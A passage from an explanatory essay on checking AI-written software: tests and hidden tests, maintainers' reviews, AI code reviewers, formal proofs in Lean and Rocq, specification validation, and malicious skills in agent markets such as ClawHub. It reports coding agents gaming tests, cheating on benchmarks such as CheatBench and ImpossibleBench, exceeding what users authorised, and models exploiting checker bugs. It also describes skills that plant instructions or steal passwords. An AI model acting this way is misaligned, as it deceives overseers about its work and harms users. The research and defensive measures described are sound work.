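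Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records couldn't use columns from the part that joined tables. Zhao and colleagues also call this reward hacking, which stretches the term, since a programmer who found the combinations too difficult would leave the same gap. Either way, a company that sees only the visible tests has the same practical problem.

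Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler from Carlini's project. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, which is better than Modular's criticism would suggest. But it accepted many invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted the agents to write checks for invalid ones.

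The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. In September 2026, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents assignments in ten fields, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In software engineering, the rate was 0% for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, 10% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 53% for Kimi K3. That category counts searches for an existing fix in the project's history, which is slightly different from gaming tests. In November, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard coding tasks, nearly every model in a set that included Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tried to find the answer rather than work it out.

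OpenAI reports a similar improvement in its own models. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user had authorised 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. So cheating on code is not inevitable. But Phan and colleagues point out that a score of zero means only that an agent didn't take the particular opportunities to cheat in the test. GPT-6 Astra also still cheated in 47% of cases across all ten fields.

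### Tests compared with maintainers' judgement

Even an honest attempt can pass the tests and be wrong. In a study published in March (METR, 2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, judged 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

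The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. This figure allows for maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

Half is probably too high an estimate of how often tests pass code that doesn't work. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the change didn't fix the bug, it broke something else, or the code was poor in style or quality. Poor style matters much less if nobody will read the code, though it may make later changes harder. However, many of the rejections were for functional errors, according to The Decoder. The models also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and newer models would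 probably do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from open-source projects sometimes reject correct solutions because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 bug reports and found only one report for which the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### Security flaws in code that works

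Ordinary tests are especially weak on security because they check that a program works when people use it as intended. A test for a shop's website might confirm that a customer can open their own order, number 1001. The program would still pass if any other customer could open that order by typing its number.

WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported in June that, on 200 tasks that involved fixing real security weaknesses, Claude Fable 5 produced working code 59.8% of the time and secure code only 19.0% of the time. Even if all the secure solutions also worked, about two thirds of the working ones were insecure, and functional tests alone would have passed them.

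Every task concerned code with a known weakness, so these results don't give the rate of security flaws in AI-written code generally. The model also ran out of time unusually often, which lowers both percentages. People write insecure code too. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software within weeks, and people had written much of that software before agents existed. Without a comparison with programmers on the same tasks, the 19.0% doesn't show that models are worse. It is better evidence that a company needs separate security tests, whoever writes the code.

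### What AI reviewers find and miss

Two measures of a reviewer's accuracy are easy to confuse:

- precision = correct findings ÷ all findings;
- recall = faults found ÷ all faults present.

A reviewer that reports one obvious bug and misses nine others has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%.

The best-known figure for an AI reviewer measures precision. Engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026). Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to limit false alarms, and rank the findings by severity. The system finds problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines.

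In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Such AI reviews typically cost $15 to $25 each. At $15, a company that merged 2,500 changes a day, as Anthropic did in May, would pay $37,500 a day.

Anthropic has also published a figure closer to recall. In June it estimated that its AI reviewer, if it had checked every change, would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. All of these bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so catching a third would have been valuable, but the rest would still have reached users. Osmani suspects that people missed so many of them because code that fails in use often looks fine in a review. If so, an AI reviewer that only reads the code has the same difficulty.

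The figure of a third doesn't show what would happen if AI review replaced human review. The sample contains only bugs that people missed, so it leaves out those that people caught but an AI reviewer might have missed. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the code, so the result provides little information about how well Claude reviews its own code.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues measured a narrower skill by asking models to identify attempts to game the tests. The models caught 86% to 89% of the attempts on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on more realistic bug reports. A company using one of these models to monitor its coding agents would have missed at least a third of the cheating on realistic work. Current models may do better, but they would also be monitoring more capable agents.

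### Which remedies researchers have measured

People who favour testing over reading have several answers to these findings, and researchers have measured some of them far better than others.

Hidden tests have the most evidence behind them. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, partly because of the benchmark's design, since an agent can hardly pass a wrong test it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' success on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored most of that success, but agents could still write special cases for the tested inputs. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed the fake compiler at once. However, hidden tests only detect a bad program, and someone still has to produce a good one.

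Adding more visible tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points.

Zhong and colleagues also tried giving models clearer instructions and the option to stop and report a faulty task. The table shows how often the models passed tasks with contradictory tests.

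| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug reports | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug reports | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop | Bug reports | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | Bug reports | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, but it is still an easy precaution. It makes sense for honest agents too, because an agent that can only submit code has no good way to report that a test is wrong.

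Asking an agent to review its own progress for signs of gaming is less dependable. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up GPU kernels. In 78.5% of cases, the kernel ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a complete model. Some of these kernels may have been real improvements to a step that takes little of the total time. Having the agents review their work after each apparent improvement lowered the share to 59.1%, but it raised the comparable share on a set of algorithm problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

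There is no comparable evidence that mutation scores protect against gaming, and they would have been badly misleading for the fake compiler. In a program made of stored answers, changing almost any answer makes a test fail, so the mutation score would be excellent.

The case for using reviewers built on different models is also mostly theoretical. Monperrus recommends them to catch defects that a single reviewer misses, but he presents no new experiment. A useful experiment would collect faulty code written by one model, have that model and another company's model review it, and compare the faults each missed.

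Gradual release means giving a new version to a small share of users first. There seems to be little published evidence of how many faults it catches in AI-written code, but it addresses a weakness of the 3/*n* limit because the inputs come from real customers. If 1% of a shop's customers use the new version and it handles 3,000 orders without a fault, the failure rate across similar orders, including those of exactly 50 euros, is probably below one in 1,000. This works only if someone notices the faults, and a customer wrongly charged for delivery may never complain. The first users also bear the risk, which is acceptable for book recommendations but not for insulin doses.

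## What a proof leaves unchecked

Random tests would probably miss the faulty delivery rule, which goes wrong only for orders of exactly 50 euros. A proof would expose it, but a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so someone has to check the specification instead of the code. This saves work when the specification is short. For the large Lean proofs in mathematics, people had to read only a brief statement, while a machine checked millions of lines. Few programs have a purpose simple enough to state so briefly, and a model now often writes the specification as well as the code.

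### What the zlib theorem covers

Claude's readable Lean version of the compression library zlib passed the library's existing tests before Claude proved anything about it. The main theorem, as de Moura gives it in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, is

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

for every string of bytes *d* smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level *l*. Claude also proved that data survives the round trip in gzip, a related format, and in DEFLATE, the compression method that both formats use.

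The theorem doesn't guarantee that a file gets any smaller, because functions that leave the data unchanged also satisfy it. No program could meet a requirement that every file get shorter and still restore them all. There are 2ⁿ different files of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two files would have to shrink to the same result. A realistic requirement would have to refer to the files people actually compress, which nobody can define exactly. The assurance that the library compresses anything comes from its tests, which would presumably expose a program that doesn't.

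The theorem also covers only the decompression of data that the library itself compressed. If an attacker sends a file that the library's compressor could never have produced, the decompressor could do anything with it and the theorem would still be true.

The 1 GiB limit came from the way Claude built the proof. By June 2026, a presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, showed a version that lets the caller set a maximum output size instead. This can protect against small files that expand enormously. But the new theorem covers only data within the maximum, so a decompressor that ignored the setting would also satisfy the theorem.

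In April 2026 a programmer looked for bugs that the proofs had missed. As kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes, the programmer removed the theorems, so that a Claude agent wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be proved, and had the agent fuzz the library. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it found two faults outside the proofs:

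- The part that reads ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- The Lean runtime, which manages memory for every Lean program, could reserve too little. To store *n* bytes it reserved *n* + 24, and 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23, so a program could write far beyond the space it had. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

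The clean result for the library's own code is encouraging, but the round-trip theorem probably explains little of it, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program. The blog compares this result with an earlier study of CompCert, in which testers found bugs in an unproved part of the compiler but none in the proved optimisations.

### Code that departed from its proved model

A proof may also be about a simplified model of a program. This mattered to Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain. The computers that run Monad accept transactions before they know the senders' current balances, so they rely on balances from three blocks earlier. So that senders can still pay their fees, the system normally keeps 10 MON (Monad's currency) of each account in reserve. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that any transaction the system accepts can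 pay its fee.

Before any code existed, Category Labs found a mistake in the design while trying to prove that fees would be paid. The design checked only the sender's balance, but a transaction from Bob could trigger a program that emptied Alice's account just before her own transaction ran.

Programmers then wrote the reserve check in C++ without proving that it matched the model. Monad runs transactions in parallel on provisional balances, and originally reran a transaction if a balance it had used turned out different. A new feature relaxed this rule, because a transfer of 1 MON works whether the sender has 100 MON or 99. Each part of the program now had to record what it required of a balance. The reserve check, which had stayed on a separate branch because of other work, didn't do this properly. With unlucky timing, a transaction that couldn't pay its fee got through and crashed a computer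 on the test network.

Category Labs fixed the bug long before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function matches the model. A related check in Rust remained unproved, and the proof about the model still assumed seven properties of the rest of the system.

The formal specification could have helped even without a proof. In repeated trials in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find the bug from the C++ code and the design document. Given the specification, it first produced a bogus proof sketch, but it found the bug when asked for a counterexample. Category Labs reports that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample immediately if asked, so looking for one first is a quick precaution.

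### False theorems that passed a checker

Checkers have bugs too. According to *Lean4Lean*, no one ever reported a bug that let Lean 3's kernel accept a false theorem. Lean 4's kernel added features for speed, which introduced several such bugs. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* fixed one on 22 July 2026 that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug mattered only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so checking an exported proof avoided it.

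A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's explanation that the kernel failed to check certain parameters that a data type declares but never uses, so someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to prove anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

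The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameters, but that version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited it as well as Lean's. Another checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because it used a translation of the same part of Lean's kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

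Independent checkers are still valuable, since the false proof needed two different bugs. But they have to be up to date and really independent. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends upgrading nanoda along with Lean. The essay *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* warns that if developers train models to get past a checker, the models will learn to exploit its bugs. This is plausible because models have readily exploited faulty tests. A stronger defence is to prove the checker correct, as with con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

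A compiler can undermine a proof in a different way. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed Lean accepting a few lines as a proof of the theorem. Trail of Bits, a security company, had found a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled code of the function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the piece starts at an astronomically large position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction any statement can be proved, including the theorem.

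The trick relied on a command that makes Lean trust compiled code. The command adds an axiom, so checking that a proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms exposes it, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem was not affected. Ordinary software is more exposed to mismatches between a function's definition and its compiled version, because people prove theorems about the definition but run the compiled version. A program could therefore have a valid proof and still return the wrong text.

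The processor can be wrong too. In 1994, mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium gave wrong answers to some divisions. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A proof about a program that used division would have assumed the processor divided correctly. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries have the same limit because they are about a mathematical model of a processor, not a physical chip.

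### Verified specifications that require too little

Faults in the checker are rare compared with faults in specifications. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,934 Java method specifications that an automatic verifier had accepted. Models had written nearly all of these specifications from existing code.

Of the accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the result. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct results tried and rejected at least three quarters of the incorrect ones. One method switched lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. Its specification required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have satisfied it.

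A specification can also pass the verifier trivially by excluding inputs. The verifier accepted 94% of the specifications that Houdini, an older tool, generated for one set of methods, but only 2% passed the two-part test. Houdini's preconditions usually contradicted one another, so they excluded every valid input and left nothing to prove.

Five of the six models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones would probably do better. People also write faulty specifications, including half of the reference specifications in CLEVER. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to check a specification before anyone relies on it.

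### Trying a specification on right and wrong answers

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, recommends testing a specification on examples, which is possible before any code exists. The specification should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. For sorting the list 2, 1, 2, the right answer is 1, 2, 2. The table shows how two versions of the sorting specification handle four wrong answers.

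| Wrong answer | Items must be in order | Items must be in order and occur as often as before |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1, 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 1, 1, 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |

The usual score is

rejection rate = wrong answers rejected ÷ wrong answers tried,

which is 1/4 for the weaker version and 4/4 for the stronger one. Lahiri describes a specification by GPT-4 for finding the items that two lists share. Experts had rated it "strong", but automatic tests showed that an empty list always satisfied it. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, but didn't require every shared item to be in the result.

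Agents can use this feedback as they write. When Misu and colleagues showed such scores to OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks for which it wrote an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one set of Java methods and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first set, but its rise from 23% to 28% on the second could be due to chance. The final scores were based on tests the agents hadn't seen.

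The right answers in that experiment came from programs that already worked, but for new software someone has to supply them. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a model generates the examples along with the specification. This catches contradictions between the two, but if the model's interpretation of the request is wrong, both may contain the same mistake.

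Another way to test a specification is to give the verifier deliberately broken programs and see whether it rejects them. But a failed proof doesn't show that the specification rules out the program, because the verifier may have run out of time. Misu and colleagues examined an earlier measure that counted every failure as a rejection. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of these failures occurred because the postcondition ruled out the broken program. *Spec-Harness* therefore counts a wrong answer as rejected only if the verifier proves that the specification excludes it.

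### Writing a specification twice

Two people who translate a contract separately can compare their versions to find mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to formal specifications. Asking a model many times and taking the most common answer can fail. In one task, the correct output was the last position at which a list's value falls, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 attempts, only five were correct, and eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when the values do fall.

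Dai and colleagues instead had a model write each specification in two purpose-built notations with different building blocks. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved that the two versions meant the same thing. The table shows the share of accepted specifications that ruled out every faulty program tried and never rejected a correct output. The solver had to confirm at least 80% of the correct outputs but could fail to reach a verdict on the rest. The model was Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning switched on.

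| Method | HumanEval+ (short functions) | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every specification | 49% | 32% |
| Take the most common one | 70% | 61% |
| Translate into English and back | 76% | 43% |
| Compare two notations | 81% | 69% |

When the solver had to confirm every correct output, comparing notations still did best on the contest problems, at 64%. On the short functions it did worse than translation into English, at 69% against 71%.

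The improvement came with lower coverage. Across all the models tested, comparing notations produced an accepted specification for only 30% of the short functions and 9% of the contest problems, while taking the most common answer did so for 73% and 49%. But the models' first attempts had included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so many of the specifications accepted by taking the most common answer must have been wrong. A company is usually better off having a task marked as unresolved than relying on a wrong specification.

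Mistakes in the two notations weren't fully independent. When both versions of a contest specification were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for two versions in an ordinary notation. On the short functions, the rate fell only from 25.2% to 21.9%. The same model wrote both versions. Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap further, although Dai and colleagues cite evidence that different models also share errors.

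A solver's proof that two specifications agree can be worthless. Sosso and colleagues point out that two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. They also found 13 CLEVER tasks for which a model's specification and the reference were both reasonable but followed different readings of the English. Such disagreement can be useful because it shows the customer that the request needs clarifying.

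### Translating a specification back into English

Most people who order software can't read Lean or Dafny, so a model might translate the specification back into English for them. If that model knows the original request, it may repeat the request instead of describing the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore hid the request from the translating model and used a second model to compare the translation with the request.

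In one example, the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the specification described removing the last. The translator reported that the result contained everything except the last item, and the second model spotted the difference. Amster and colleagues scored each method as

average accuracy = (share of good specifications accepted + share of bad ones flagged) ÷ 2.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
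|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the specification | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| The same, with a list of common mistakes and harmless rewordings | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| claimcheck | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

All the bad Dafny specifications had already passed Dafny's verifier, and claimcheck flagged 94.5% of them. But the Dafny examples came from only 62 textbook programs, and the other examples were mathematics problems. Specifications for a hotel booking system would be longer and could leave out things that the request also left out. Stronger second models also benefited less from the translation, and the strongest barely benefited, at least in a version of the experiment that let them see the specification too.

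All of these methods compare a specification with examples, broken programs or another text. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether the specification is right, and describes a system called TiCoder that asks the user about cases where possible programs give different results. If the request is to find the items that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" shows that the user doesn't want repeats. Users can answer questions like this without knowing formal logic. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

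### What people can and can't specify

Memory safety means roughly that a program never uses memory it has no right to use. It needs little specification because this requirement is the same for a game and a banking app. The Rust language enforces it automatically, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. According to Lean FRO, these sections account for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Programmers usually state the conditions for using them safely only in comments. A team at Google is building a tool for stating these conditions in Lean so that agents can prove them. Memory safety wouldn't have prevented the crash in zlib's archive reader, though, because running out of memory isn't a memory-safety error.

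Usability is much harder to specify. Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, and the proof about fees did not rule this out. Category Labs later worked out an exact rule that would have prevented it: cancel a transaction only if it could leave some future transaction unable to pay its fee. But it did so only after an internal review found the problem, and it knows of no general definition of "user-friendly" to prove code against.

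People can define fairness exactly and still disagree about which definition to use. Suppose 80% of loan applicants in one town and 60% in another would repay. A bank that approved exactly those people would give the same answer to everyone who would repay, but it would approve 80% of applicants in the first town and 60% in the second. To make the rates equal, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. A proof can show that the bank's program meets either definition, but it can't settle which definition is right.

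De Moura accepts that a specification for a voting system or a medical device involves values as well as logic. He replies that a formal, public specification at least lets people inspect those choices, and that AI can explain the specification to people who can't read it. The *claimcheck* results give the second point some support.

He also argues that trying to prove a property exposes wrong assumptions. Monad's design fault is a good example, but a proof attempt exposes an assumption only if it makes a stated property false. A compressor that does nothing satisfies the round-trip theorem, so trying to prove the theorem would never reveal that it omits the requirement to save space.

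Two programs can each meet their own specification and still fail together. For example, two checkout programs might each correctly find one copy of a book in stock and both sell it. In a Lobsters discussion of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, one commenter raises this problem to dispute de Moura's claim that people can safely combine proved components. De Moura does require the components to share a specification, as another commenter suggests. In the bookstore example, his claim holds if the shared specification forbids selling the same copy twice, but someone has to think of that rule.

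Another commenter describes people who generate specifications with AI and then prove things that follow trivially from their own definitions. They might define a valid order as one that has been paid for or approved, and prove that an order that is neither is invalid. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the program ever checks for payment. The only people the commenter had seen avoid this mistake already knew the specification language.

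Tegmark's plan leaves the specification to people, which prevents a model from setting itself an easy target, but people can still leave things out of the specification. Signal Shot, a joint project of his foundation, Signal and Lean FRO, aims to verify both the messaging protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Covering both should prevent the kind of mismatch that crashed Monad's test computer, but the project's developers still have to decide which properties users need.

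## Whether code from another AI system can be trusted

The developers of Signal Shot can assume that whoever wrote the code they are proving wanted it to work, but an agent that accepts a program from a stranger can't. Suppose a shop's agent pays suppliers' invoices, and another company's agent offers it a routine that reads an invoice and returns the amount due and the bank account to pay. Using the routine would save the work of writing one, but the sender may have designed it to steal money. The shop's agent has to decide whether to run it, probably without a person looking at it.

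### One secret input among 2⁶⁴

Suppose the routine works perfectly except on an invoice with one particular 64-bit reference number, for which it returns the sender's own bank account. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the shop tests *n* different numbers at random, its chance of finding the bad one is

*n* ÷ 2⁶⁴.

For a billion tests, that is one chance in 18 billion. A computer running a billion tests every second would need about 585 years to try every number. Making the number one bit longer would double that time with no extra effort from the sender.

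Suppose a routine fails only on invoices that contain a particular number. If it passed a billion tests on random invoices, the 3/*n* rule would imply that it probably fails on fewer than three random invoices in a billion. But a sender who knows the number can cause the failure by including it in an invoice. Examining the program is more likely to reveal the problem than random testing, because the program must contain code that reacts to the number.

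Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a similar problem with real programs. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills from two public collections in a closed environment for up to 60 seconds each, with fake passwords as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious. They then examined 413 of the unconfirmed skills. Of these, 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session, which suggests that the test missed about 80 such attacks in all. Another 93.2% contained code that would run only under conditions the test hadn't met. Liu, Chen and colleagues don't say how many of those conditions would have led to harm, so the true number of malicious skills could be many times higher than 157.

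### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Reading a program's source isn't always enough either. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and put both tricks into the new compiler it produces. After compiling this version once, he could delete both tricks from the source. From then on, the source of the compiler and of the password program would look clean, but every new copy of either would be compromised.

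Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out trusting nearly all software, including whatever an agent writes for its owner, but the danger is real. In 2015, attackers persuaded programmers to use a tampered copy of Apple's development tools, which by one estimate put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

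David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in a 2009 dissertation, building on an idea of Henry Spencer's. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was made by compiling its own source with itself, and the check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect compiler, but it should behave the same way because both come from the same source.
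2. Use this result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler. If nobody has tampered with either, every byte should match.

If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's tricks, the output of the second step lacks them and the bytes differ. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, and even malicious code of its own, as long as it has no tricks that affect this check. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

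The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building a whole system from source, have used the method. They got identical bytes on three versions of Linux, each with a different version of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this result but notes that the three set-ups were fairly similar, so it adds only limited confidence.

A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to check that the source is harmless. Wheeler's method has no obvious equivalent for an AI model trained to insert weaknesses, because a model has no readable source from which an independent party could rebuild it and compare the bytes. His main idea, that two checks from unrelated suppliers are harder to corrupt than one, still applies to checking the programs the model writes.

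### Malicious skills in public markets

Agents already get code from strangers through public skill markets, though many skills contain only instructions. The best-known market is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early February 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills were malicious. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of these used fake installation requirements to put password-stealing software on Macs.

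Koi (2026) had raised its count of malicious skills to 824 by 16 February, as the market grew to more than 10,700 skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another team that had already attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings.

Published rates for malicious skills vary enormously, mostly because researchers count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted careless mistakes as well as malice, because its tool couldn't reliably tell them apart. The security company Snyk reported serious flaws and confirmed attacks separately. *MalSkills* (2026) used a new scanner on a large collection, and two researchers checked what it flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues,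 2026) published the verdicts of ClawHub's own automatic review.

| Study | Skills | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one weakness, deliberate or careless | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, mid-February | over 10,700 | Malicious | about 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by a person | 1.9% |
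| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Malicious, according to ClawHub's review | 0.3% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | Malicious, confirmed by two people | about 0.3% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, seen to misbehave in a test | 0.16% |

The confirmed rates at the bottom are minimums, since nobody examined every skill by hand. They also depend heavily on a few attackers. One attacker was responsible for over half of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub came mostly from a few large campaigns. An attacker can raise the rate a great deal by uploading the same skill 600 times, without necessarily reaching many more people.

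In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on attackers who copied existing AI skills and later added password-stealing code to the copies. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, but attackers have inflated download counts before, so the number of victims may be much smaller. The number of installations would be a better measure of harm than downloads.

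### What the markets changed

At the time of the February attacks, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. By the end of May, each skill had to pass an automatic review first. Three scanners examine the skill, and a model uses their findings to classify it as clean, suspicious or malicious. Of the skills Koc and colleagues studied, 37.8% were suspicious, meaning that users should investigate them before trusting them. Other markets also added scanners, and the two collections that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied removed all 157 malicious skills.

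ClawHub's three scanners rarely flag the same skills, partly because they examine different things. Although 52.8% of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner, only 0.69% were flagged by all three. VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector, which analyses a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests, flagged 14. Fifty of the malicious skills were missed by every scanner, and the review caught them from other information, such as where they came from.

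Accuracy also varies widely between products. On *MalSkillBench*'s test set, one scanner found 8.7% of the malicious skills and another found 98.4%. The second scanner also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills.

False alarms may explain many of the high figures. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in March that ClawHub's checks had flagged 46.8% of its skills. They compared 2,887 flagged skills from several sources with the software projects they belonged to. A skill that reads passwords, for example, looks suspicious on its own but reasonable as part of a password manager. After this comparison, only 15 skills, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but the 0.52% may be too low because an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

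### Hashes and signatures

The weakest guarantee concerns where a program came from and whether anyone has changed it. A hash, like the ones Agora's agents use to check that they have the same document, changes if even one byte of the program changes. To show where the program came from, the sender can add a digital signature created with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key approved those exact bytes.

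Hashes would help with one weakness Holzbauer and colleagues found. Some markets list skills without hosting them, and seven of the outside storage locations had been abandoned in a way that let a stranger take them over. This affected 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 installations. If a market recorded the hash of the version it had checked, an agent could refuse any replacement.

A hash doesn't protect against changes outside the file. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration from June in which a security firm published a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. After the skill passed every check, the firm changed the page, which would have left the skill's hash unchanged. An agent is safer if it refuses skills that load anything it hasn't checked.

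A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. Wheeler quotes the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, who warn that even properly signed code may contain a back door if a developer is malicious, acts under pressure or has a compromised laptop. Signatures are more useful when people know the signer and can hold them responsible. As of May, ClawHub had proposed signing skills but hadn't started. Markets don't tie publishers to a verified identity, so the twelve accounts behind the February attacks looked like any other new publishers.

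### Limiting what the program can reach

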